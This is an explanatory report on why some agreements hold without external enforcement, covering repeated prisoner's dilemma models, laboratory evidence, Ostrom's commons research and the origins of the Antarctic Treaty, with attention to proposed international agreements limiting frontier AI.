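# Historical Agreements That Held Without External Enforcement, and Why

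## What counts as an agreement that holds without external enforcement?

An agreement holds without external enforcement when its parties keep it even though no authority above them can punish a breach. Most everyday agreements do have such an authority behind them. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court, and the court can send bailiffs. States have very little comparable authority above them. The closest is the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. Scientists who agree to postpone a dangerous experiment, or rival firms that agree on one size of shipping container, are often in a similar position with that agreement. Some of these agreements fell apart within a few years, while others have lasted for decades.

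Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long argued about why some agreements hold without external enforcement, and the question now bears on artificial intelligence. Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have made public promises about safety, most with no penalty for breaking them. Proposed treaties face the same gap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, with China and the NATO states as signatories, and assumes that no signatory can halt another's work. The main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation, meaning what others expect of it because of its past conduct.

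### Monitoring, retaliation and outside authority

People who say that an agreement "has no enforcement" may mean that nobody can check whether the parties comply, that nobody will respond to a breach, or that no court or regulator can punish one. An agreement can have one of these gaps without the others.

Monitoring is finding out whether the parties comply, for example through satellite photographs of missile silos or through audits. On its own it does not penalize a violator. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the answer Iklé gave a year later. A country that discovers cheating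 can restore the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, or it can go further and leave the cheater worse off than that. Iklé doubted that restoring the balance would deter much. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheater either gets away with it or ends up where it would have been anyway.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the main naval powers between the world wars, had problems with both detecting violations and responding to them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, cite Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Domestic politics hindered the response to the violations that American officials knew about or suspected.

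Most unenforced agreements rely on retaliation by the other parties. In its simplest form, the injured party stops cooperating. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) defines such an agreement as one in which the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred and the only remedy is to end the agreement. A party weighs what it would gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose if the other side found out and ended the agreement. Telser's remedy looks much like the restoration that Iklé thought too weak. Whether it deters a party depends on how much that party values the agreement, so it is a weak deterrent for a government that cares little about the treaty.

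People outside an agreement can also punish whoever breaks it. *Non-Legal Sanctions* (Panther, 1998), a survey of research on social norms, sorts punishments by who applies them. The victim may break off relations, bystanders may shun the offender, and an offender who has taken the rule to heart punishes himself with guilt. Much of what people mean by reputation works through bystanders. Their disapproval is not external enforcement, because they have no authority over the parties.

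External enforcement is punishment of a breach by an authority above the parties, such as a court, a regulator or a police force. Most of the famous cases have some monitoring and some prospect of retaliation, and lack only external enforcement. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) allows the governments that take part in its regular meetings to send observers to any station on the continent at any time, but a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. When biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, in 1974, no authority stood above them on that question. That changed soon afterwards, when the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, made safety rules a condition of its grants. So the pause itself counts as unenforced agreement, but most of the compliance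 in the following years does not.

Designers of AI agreements now deliberately make the same distinctions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement in which states add features to their data-center chips that let others verify what the chips are doing. The chips would monitor compliance but not prevent violations. Any punishment would come from the other states, which would probably stop verifying and complying themselves. Finke mentions a stronger design from the same literature, in which the signatories collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. That threat would be far more powerful, but it would still come from the parties.

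Adding external enforcement would not necessarily improve these agreements. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of individual contracts that coercive penalties crowd out the parties' own reasons to comply, and they explore whether the same could happen between states.

### Why some agreements tempt their parties to cheat

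How much punishment an agreement needs depends on what a party would gain by breaking it. The standard model of the hard case is the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is named after a story about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the model, which is older than the story, to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the research institute RAND, who in 1950 got two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

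In the prisoner's dilemma, each party either cooperates by keeping the agreement or defects by breaking it. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, that party gets the temptation, T, and the other gets the "sucker's payoff", S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the usual numbers, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first number is party 1's payoff and the second is party 2's.

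| | Party 2 cooperates | Party 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Party 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If party 2 keeps the agreement, party 1 gets 3 for keeping it and 5 for breaking it. If party 2 breaks it, party 1 gets 0 for keeping it and 1 for breaking it. Party 1 does better by defecting in either case. The same is true for party 2, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The defection gain is what a party gets by defecting minus what it gets by complying. For a party whose partner complies, it is 5 − 3 = 2.

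The basic difficulty with unenforced agreements is that a promise alone does not change these payoffs, so two self-interested parties who meet only once should not be able to keep one. Yet Flood and Dresher's players did not simply defect for a hundred rounds. John Nash, the mathematician whose theory predicted that they would, replied that a long series of games differs from a single game, and that their behavior was not evidence against defecting in a single game. If parties expect to meet again, breaking an agreement today may lose them cooperation later, so keeping it can be the better choice.

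In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do. For example, two hypothetical firms are choosing between connector A and connector B for products that have to plug into each other. Firm 1 already makes something like A and firm 2 something like B, but mismatched products are worthless to both.

| | Firm 2 picks A | Firm 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
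| **Firm 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The firms may argue for months over which connector to adopt. Once they agree on A, firm 2 has no reason to cheat, even though it preferred B, because switching to B alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. Its defection gain is −2, and firm 1's is −3. No punishment is needed, and monitoring matters much less, since a firm that secretly broke the agreement would mainly hurt itself. The firms only have to choose one option and make sure everyone knows which it is.

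Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) made this distinction central to the study of international institutions. Stein argued that coordination is self-enforcing, while agreements that solve a prisoner's dilemma need ways to watch for cheating and secure compliance. He also noted that writers use "self-enforcing" in two senses. In Telser's sense, a party complies because others would respond to a breach in ways that leave the party worse off later. In Stein's stricter sense, the breach itself immediately harms the party, however the others respond, as when someone drives on the wrong side of the road. In the broad sense that covers both, an agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, without an outside authority.

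The evidence from environmental treaties fits this picture. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* uses simple game-theoretic models to argue that states struggle both to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Scholars still dispute how often real agreements require only coordination. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticized scholars for tending to treat every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Downs and colleagues think the opposite error also occurs, with optimists about treaties tacitly assuming that there is no dilemma. They concede that the dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly. Researchers can only infer them from what the government does and, once the records open, from what it said in private.

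### Three tests of success

An agreement can work in a weak sense or a strong one, so three tests apply to every case. Did the parties keep the agreement? Did it change what they did? Did it hold when a party stood to gain by breaking it?

An undetected breach looks exactly like compliance, so a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. States can also leave agreements lawfully. Finke surveyed the major arms and environmental treaties and found that they mostly regulate how an unhappy state may leave. A state that leaves after giving notice has not broken the agreement, but if it left because staying had become burdensome, the agreement has failed the third test.

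Parties can comply with an agreement that barely changes their behavior, because they choose what to promise. Downs and colleagues explain this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she overlooks that orchestras with less rehearsal time may play easier pieces. Governments do something similar when they sign treaties that require little change. Downs and colleagues use "depth" to mean how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done without it.

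Their model of tariff treaties gives one reason why agreements may be shallow. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 percent holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating, but no threat, even of permanent retaliation, can support a cut of more than about 37 percent. As cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Countries that can threaten only weak retaliation therefore have good reason to make modest commitments, and will then have an excellent record of compliance.

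The first agreement from the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. Both sides could comply without changing much. Downs and colleagues put the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, in the same group because most of the early cuts came before ratification, though the parties later tightened the treaty considerably. The same doubt applies to unwritten rules between states. *A Theory of Customary International Law* tested four traditional areas, including diplomatic immunity and the rights of neutral countries in war, and found that most of the supposed rules reflected states doing what already suited them. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane calls this harmony, in which each party's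 selfish policy happens to serve the others, and distinguishes it from cooperation.

The second test is harder to apply than the first because it requires estimating what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, the state of affairs at signing and the trend in the years before it, but both can mislead. The treaties that cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals around 1990 look deep against either baseline, but the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, and its successor might have cut weapons anyway.

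The third test is needed because the temptation to break an agreement changes over time. Parties give up nothing by promising not to mine seabed that nobody can yet reach, and fifty years of compliance would be little evidence of how they would behave once the machines existed. T − R in the first table may be close to zero on the day of signing and large a decade later. An agreement that holds after that gap has opened is the best evidence that something other than convenience kept it. Such cases are rare, and a historian has to show that the parties knew they could gain by breaking the agreement. Agreements that solve coordination problems hardly ever face this test, because a party that breaks one alone does not gain. They can be very valuable, but they are little evidence of whether rivals can hold back from something they want.

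### How the cases were chosen

This report selects cases by the structure of the agreement. A case qualifies if identifiable parties made a commitment to one another or in public, if for some period no authority above them could punish a breach, and if enough evidence survives to apply the three tests. These criteria include treaties, research pauses, industrial standards and arms limits, which otherwise have little in common. Other writers who look to history for guidance on AI have mostly chosen technologies that resemble it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), for instance, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

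This definition also deliberately includes agreements that failed. Studying only agreements that lasted cannot show why they lasted, because the ones that collapsed may have had the same features. The Washington Naval Treaty is therefore as useful as the Antarctic Treaty, and so is a moratorium (an agreed temporary stop to an activity) that one laboratory ignored.

Some cases are borderline. The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety rules for recombinant DNA did so partly to keep outsiders from writing the rules for them. No regulator could punish them yet, but they expected regulation. Such a case qualifies for the period before enforceable rules took effect, and the threat of regulation counts as one possible reason the scientists complied.

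## What can make an agreement enforce itself?

A self-interested party in a prisoner's dilemma will keep an unenforced promise only if something offsets what it would gain by breaking it. The offset can come from the prospect of future dealings, bystanders' reactions, or the party's own conscience. Each changes either one of the four payoffs or the number of times the parties receive them, so a single inequality describes most self-enforcing agreements.

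### Meeting again

Suppose that two parties play the same game every period, with no fixed end. Each values a payoff next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, so 3 points next period are worth 3δ today and 3 points the period after are worth 3δ². Impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next period both lower δ. A government that discounts the future by 5 percent a year, and sees a 20 percent chance each year that the relationship will end, has an annual δ of about 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

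Suppose also that both parties follow a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. A party that always keeps the agreement collects R every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A party that breaks it collects T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

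R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. If a period is a year, a δ of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent, and few governments or firms discount the future that heavily. Taken at face value, the result implies that nearly every agreement between parties who keep meeting should hold.

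One reason they don't is that permanent retaliation is the harshest response available to the victim in this game, and milder ones deter less. If the victim retaliates for one period and then forgives, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. That loss is worth only 2δ today, so it doesn't deter cheating for any δ below 1. Two periods of retaliation work if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62.

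Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each party expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply, however patient they both are. Two patient rivals can therefore get stuck in mutual defection, and to get out they must change their expectations of each other at the same time. This adds a coordination problem to the original dilemma.

Laboratory experiments show that satisfying the inequality makes cooperation much more common but does not guarantee it. In the usual design, pairs of participants play for money, and after each round a random draw decides whether the game continues, so the experimenter can set δ directly. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants played a series of repeated games, each with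 a new partner. By the seventh game, they cooperated in the opening round 49 percent of the time if δ was high enough for mutual cooperation to be self-enforcing, and 14 percent of the time if it was not.

Much of the remaining variation comes from S, the payoff to a party that cooperates while the other defects. S does not appear in the inequality, because the derivation assumes that each party is sure the other will start by cooperating. Now suppose a party thinks it equally likely that its partner follows the grim trigger or always defects. Cooperating then pays only if

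δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 with the usual payoffs. Above that line, the party can afford to be more suspicious. At δ = 0.55 it has to be about 69 percent confident in its partner before cooperating pays, and at δ = 0.9 about 6 percent is enough. In the pooled data, participants cooperated 56 percent of the time when δ passed this stricter test and 16 percent when it did not, and high rates appeared only when δ was well above the line. An agreement can therefore fail because being caught out is so costly that nobody wants to go first, even if the gain from cheating is modest.

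The best-known test of repeated play is a computer tournament whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1980. Fourteen game theorists each submitted a program to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, and every program played every other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. After sharing the results, Axelrod ran a second tournament with 62 entries, in which the game continued after each round with a probability of 0.99654, giving an expected length of about 289 rounds. Tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it did well overall because it drew so many opponents into long runs of mutual cooperation.

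The tournaments show that a simple, retaliating and forgiving rule can prosper among varied opponents. They are much weaker evidence about what people do, because the ranking depended on which programs entered. But Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people do use such rules. Three strategies (always defect, the grim trigger and tit for tat) account for most of the behavior in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated or elicited strategies. People also seem to cooperate mainly for the reason the theory gives. Generosity in other games did not predict who would cooperate when the threshold was met, and most participants in one survey said they mainly aimed to earn the most points in the long run.

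### Hidden breaches and small temptations

The inequality assumes that the victim notices a breach immediately and responds in the next period. Suppose instead that the breach stays hidden and the cheater collects T for k periods before the punishment starts. Breaking the agreement is then worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ),

and keeping it is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The original result is the case k = 1. With the usual payoffs and k = 4, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84.

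A smaller gain from cheating lowers the threshold. If T is 3.2 instead of 5, the cheater gains 0.2 instead of 2, and the threshold falls to 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. One way to achieve this is to structure the agreement so that a party can cheat on only a tenth of it before the others notice and respond. The table gives the lowest δ at which the agreement holds.

| | Hidden for 1 period | Hidden for 4 periods | Hidden for 10 periods |
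|---|---|---|---|
| **Large temptation (T = 5)** | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| **Small temptation (T = 3.2)** | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

If the periods are years, a δ of 0.93 means discounting the future at about 7 percent a year, which is an ordinary rate for a business. So when the temptation to defect is large and breaches can stay hidden for a decade, an agreement is close to failing even if the parties are patient. With the small temptation, it can survive the same secrecy. Monitoring and a low gain from defection can largely substitute for each other, but an agreement that lacks both is unlikely to last.

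The threshold also rises when the parties have less to lose from the agreement's collapse. Raising P from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. As T grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, so any given level of patience eventually becomes insufficient.

Experiments support the point about temptation. In a study by Christian Rojas, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, participants played sellers who could collude to keep output low, and demand changed from round to round. They colluded less when they learned that demand would be high, which made cheating more profitable, and more again when demand fell.

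The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave each player a private and sometimes false report of what the other had done. When reports were right 90 percent of the time, players cooperated in 78 percent of opening rounds. When reports were right 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance, players cooperated in 44 percent, about what one would expect from strangers who play once. But other experiments found that a 10 percent error rate did little harm, because players adapted by waiting for two or three bad reports before retaliating. This is sensible, since under a grim trigger an occasional false alarm will destroy any agreement. Waiting also gives a cheater some room, because it in effect means accepting a larger k.

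### The last round

If both parties know which round is the last, the theory predicts that cooperation unravels. Nothing done in the last round can affect later play, so both will defect in it, as they would in a single game. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This is true for any value of δ, whether there are ten rounds or a thousand.

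People do not reason all the way back from the last round to the first. Flood and Dresher's colleagues cooperated for much of their hundred rounds, and so did many participants in later experiments with a known length. But cooperation reliably falls close to zero in the final round of games with a known length, while games that end at random show no similar fall. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared the two kinds directly and found significantly more cooperation in games with a random ending than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end. Participants also cooperated about four times as often when the chance of another round was three in four as when they met only once.

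This suggests leaving the end date of real agreements open. It also suggests that an open-ended agreement is still at risk when a party privately learns it will soon leave, go bankrupt or lose office, because that party has reached its own last round and its partners may not know.

### More parties

Punishment works less well when an agreement has many parties. Suppose each party slips by accident in one period out of a hundred. Two parties get through a period without a slip 98 percent of the time, but a hundred parties do so only 37 percent of the time, so a rule that ends cooperation at the first breach would soon end it. It is also harder to tell who slipped in a large group. And if everyone else punishes a breach by ceasing to cooperate, the punishment also hurts all the parties that kept their word.

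In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled treaties that no third party can enforce, covering shared resources such as the atmosphere. In his main model, a treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, has published a worked example with ten identical countries that all suffer from the same pollutant.

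Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to each of the ten countries. A country's own cost is one-eighth of the square of its cut, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because one more would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, so each member cuts 40 units multiplied by the number of members.

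| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A treaty with three members is stable. A member that leaves still gets 4,600, and an outsider that joins as the fourth member gets 5,600 instead of 6,200. When it joins, the other three each raise their cut from 120 to 160, and the newcomer raises its own by 120. The 240 extra units are worth 2,400 to the newcomer, but its costs rise by 3,000. A treaty of all ten countries is unstable, because a single country that left would get 32,600 instead of 20,000.

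A treaty with three members raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, which closes about 12 percent of the gap to the 200,000 that full cooperation would bring. With this type of cost curve, the stable number of members is three however many countries there are. Other curves can support a treaty that every country signs, but when there are many countries, this happens only if full cooperation would be barely better than none. This is because one country's departure from a large treaty hurts the remaining members very little, so it is in their interest to respond only a little, which is not enough to deter countries from leaving. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tariffs, where weak retaliation could support only small cuts.

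Barrett also tried a model with repeated play, in which punishments must survive renegotiation. If all the others stop cutting pollution to punish one cheater, they also harm themselves, and the cheater can propose that everybody forget the matter and start again. Because they would be better off accepting, the cheater has no reason to fear the threat. The model therefore allows only punishments that the punishers would rather carry out than cancel, and its results for large numbers of countries were equally discouraging.

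This pessimism comes partly from assuming that countries are identical and can punish a free rider only by polluting more. A ban on trade with outsiders would hurt a free rider far more and the other members less. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, because a country that stays out breaks no promise. He thought that trade restrictions strong enough to do this might lack credibility and legitimacy, and he recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

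### Punishment by bystanders

Reputation can help when two parties rarely meet. If a merchant trades with ten partners in turn, one per period, and only the victim punishes cheating, a merchant who cheats loses nothing until that partner's turn comes again ten periods later. With the usual payoffs, he needs a δ of about 0.93 to stay honest, the same as when a breach stays hidden for ten periods. If all ten partners refuse to cooperate with a known cheater, the punishment starts with the next trade, and a δ of 0.5 is enough again.

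For this to work, the victim has to report the breach, the report has to be believable, and the next partner has to know whom he is dealing with. Bystanders must also be able to tell a cheater from someone who refused to cooperate with a cheater, or each punishment will look like a new offense. Checking a stranger's record also takes time and money, and each merchant would like to leave that to the others.

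Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a private judge could meet all these conditions. Their model is based on the Champagne fairs of medieval France, where merchants from distant cities traded with people they might never see again. Before a trade, a merchant can pay the judge to learn whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats him, he can bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, so this is still not external enforcement, but he records those who do not. Merchants cheat anyone with an unpaid judgment and deal honestly with everyone else, so a cheater who expects to come back finds it cheaper to pay. The judge hears complaints only from merchants who made the inquiry first, so each merchant has a selfish reason to pay for one.

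Michihiro Kandori (1992) studied whether a group can sustain cooperation without such an institution. In one of his models, players meet at random, do not know who their partners are, and see only what happens in their own games. Each player cooperates until someone defects on him, then defects on everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the group until others defect on the person who started it. If the group is small enough, fear of that collapse can keep everyone cooperating, even though nobody can identify a cheater.

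People in laboratory experiments mostly do not behave as Kandori's mechanism requires. John Duffy and Jack Ochs had participants meet at random in groups of 6 and 14, with a δ of 0.9, which was high enough for the mechanism to work. Cooperation soon fell to about the level seen among strangers who play once, while fixed pairs with the same payoffs kept cooperating. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari got more cooperation with groups of four, though their payoffs made cooperation attractive even in a single game.

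Camera and Casari also found that telling participants everything the group had done, without saying who did it, helped less than telling them who had done what. When participants knew identities, they cooperated with a new partner 89 percent of the time if they had seen him cooperate with somebody else, 62 percent if they had seen him defect on somebody else, and 40 percent if he had defected on them. Bystanders therefore punished defectors, but less than victims did. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, also concludes from theory that how far cooperation extends depends on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

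### Norms

A shared norm, a rule that members of a group think they ought to follow and expect one another to follow, can directly reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose guilt and the disapproval of friends lower a cheater's payoff by 1.5 points. The temptation payoff drops from 5 to 3.5 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. If the reduction is more than 2 points, keeping the agreement is the better choice even in a single meeting. Economists sometimes object that one can explain anything by adding the right amount of guilt. The objection is fair unless there is evidence of the norm apart from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

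Robert Ellickson, a law professor, studied how cattle ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle that ate crops and gardens. In some parts of the county the law made the cattle's owner liable for the damage, and in others it mostly did not. Ellickson (1991) reported in *Order without Law* that this legal difference hardly affected how residents handled such damage. They believed that a good neighbor takes responsibility for his animals wherever they stray, and they settled matters on that basis, often without knowing the law. They kept rough mental accounts of favors and injuries and let small debts cancel out. If a neighbor would not cooperate, they first gossiped about him, then threatened his trespassing cattle, and only very rarely sued.

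These neighbors dealt with one another constantly, over matters such as fences, water and looking after each other's animals, so it is hard to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of expecting future dealings. Ellickson's claim covers only close-knit groups, whose members have continuing power over one another and know what the others have been doing.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking more, but all lose if everybody does. Ostrom's *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002) reviews the evidence that many such groups write and enforce their own rules. She gave up looking for particular rules that worked everywhere because the successful ones varied so much from place to place. The long-lived systems had more general features in common,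 which she called design principles.

In those systems, the resource has clear boundaries and it is clear who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. The monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders, and users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government recognizes the users' right to organize, and where the resource is part of a larger system, the organization has several layers. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles and found that about two-thirds supported them.

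The light first penalty is the most striking difference from the grim trigger. When Ostrom's group coded case studies of several dozen fisheries and irrigation systems, they found none whose users relied on permanent retaliation. A small fine lets an offender know that the others have noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones complying, while someone who broke the rule by accident loses little.

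Self-governing groups can do better than official ones. In a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, Wai Fung Lam found that those run by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food than those run by the government, after allowing for differences in terrain and size. Still, these groups were small, their members depended on the resource for a living, and the state at least left them alone. Ostrom did not expect most groups to succeed. She argued that a group will write rules only if enough members to adopt them each expect the benefits to outweigh the burden of negotiating the rules, changing their habits and keeping watch afterwards.

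### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Game theory predicts that a group that can talk but cannot enforce agreements will behave just like a group that cannot talk. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this prediction. The title is a reply to Thomas Hobbes's line that covenants without the sword are but words.

In each round, eight participants at computers each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The pool paid less per token as the group invested more in it. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but self-interested players would be expected to put in 8 each, or 64 in total, which would earn 39 percent of the best possible return. In some versions, participants could meet face to face and agree on a plan before deciding in private at their screens. In others, they could pay a fee to fine another participant,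 whom they knew only by a number. The table gives the results as shares of the best possible return.

| | Return before fines and fees | Return after fines and fees | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talk, no fines** | 21% | 21% | – |
| **One talk** | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| **Talk before every round** | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| **Fines only** | 37% | 9% | – |
| **One talk, imposed fines** | 85% | 67% | – |
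| **One talk, then a vote for fines** | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Talk alone more than doubled the return, although nobody could enforce what the group agreed. Fines alone left people worse off than having neither talk nor fines, since participants fined one another too much, sometimes apparently in revenge for an earlier fine. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best, and they hardly needed to use them.

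Talk does more than help a group work out its best plan. When Robert Moir told participants which plan would earn the group the most, their behavior changed only in the round right after the announcement. According to Ostrom, talk also lets people commit themselves to one another, see that most of the others follow through, and scold the unknown person who did not. The temptation to cheat still mattered. When participants had only 10 tokens each to invest, and so could do less damage by cheating, repeated talk brought them to 99 percent of the best possible return.

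Later experiments also found that talk helps, but their results on fines are less consistent. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment with a similar shared resource in which talk improved cooperation and returns, but fines among participants improved neither, with or without talk. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a version of the experiment with forest users in Colombian villages. Villagers who could talk restrained themselves more than those under an imposed limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

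### What these games leave out

Participants in Ostrom's experiments earned between 15 and 25 dollars for about an hour of play. A government that considers breaking an arms treaty has more at stake, and nobody has shown that people reason the same way in both situations. Higher stakes might make them more careful about the future or more eager to cheat.

Laboratory subjects know the payoffs, which usually stay the same. States and firms have to guess what the other side gains by cheating, and they often guess wrong. They also get little practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases opening cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Most governments negotiate a given kind of treaty once or twice, so they may behave more like beginners.

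The experimenter is also a kind of outside authority, who makes sure that every player gets paid, stays in the game and does only what the rules permit. No player can eliminate another, whereas a firm can drive its rival out of business. Each player is also one person with one set of aims, but a government's δ depends on which faction is in power and how soon it faces an election, and a minister may profit from a breach that harms the country.

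Experiments could also understate how well real parties can cooperate, because they leave out some things that help. Most of these games hide the players' names, while states and large firms know whom they are dealing with. They have decades of history and many other dealings with one another that they could lose. They also talk all the time, and talk was the most effective remedy in the common-pool experiments.

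Laboratory findings about what makes cooperation easier or harder probably apply to real agreements better than findings about exact thresholds do. Even within the laboratory, Dal Bó and Fréchette advise caution about results that depend on the exact value of δ, because participants may not quite believe the odds the experimenter announces. They put more trust in differences between treatments. Nobody can measure a government's δ well enough to say whether it is above 0.84. It is much safer to say that an agreement becomes harder to keep when breaches stay hidden longer or bring a larger gain.

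## Why has the Antarctic Treaty held since 1959?

The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since June 1961. No party has left, and nobody has produced evidence of a military base, a weapons test or a nuclear explosion south of 60 degrees south latitude, where the treaty applies. The parties include the United States, Russia and China, as well as Britain and Argentina, which fought each other in the Falklands War.

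The obvious explanation is that nobody has wanted anything in Antarctica enough to violate the treaty for it. Most of the same governments also manage the profitable fishing around the continent, so their record in managing it partly tests that explanation.

### From the Geophysical Year to the treaty

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends toward South America. In February 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was unloading stores. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognized no other country's claim, and reserved the right to make claims later. In 1948 the United States proposed that eight countries govern the continent jointly,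 without the Soviet Union. Most of the others disliked the idea, and in 1950 the Soviet Union announced that it would not recognize any settlement made without it.

During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide program of coordinated scientific measurements in 1957 and 1958, twelve countries worked in and around Antarctica: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The organizers had agreed informally in Paris in 1955 that the work would not affect anyone's claim. The Soviet Union built stations in the sector that Australia claimed, the United States built one at the South Pole, where several claims meet, and nobody tried to stop them. The Soviet Union also made clear that it would stay after the program ended, so the claimants could no longer hope for a settlement that excluded it.

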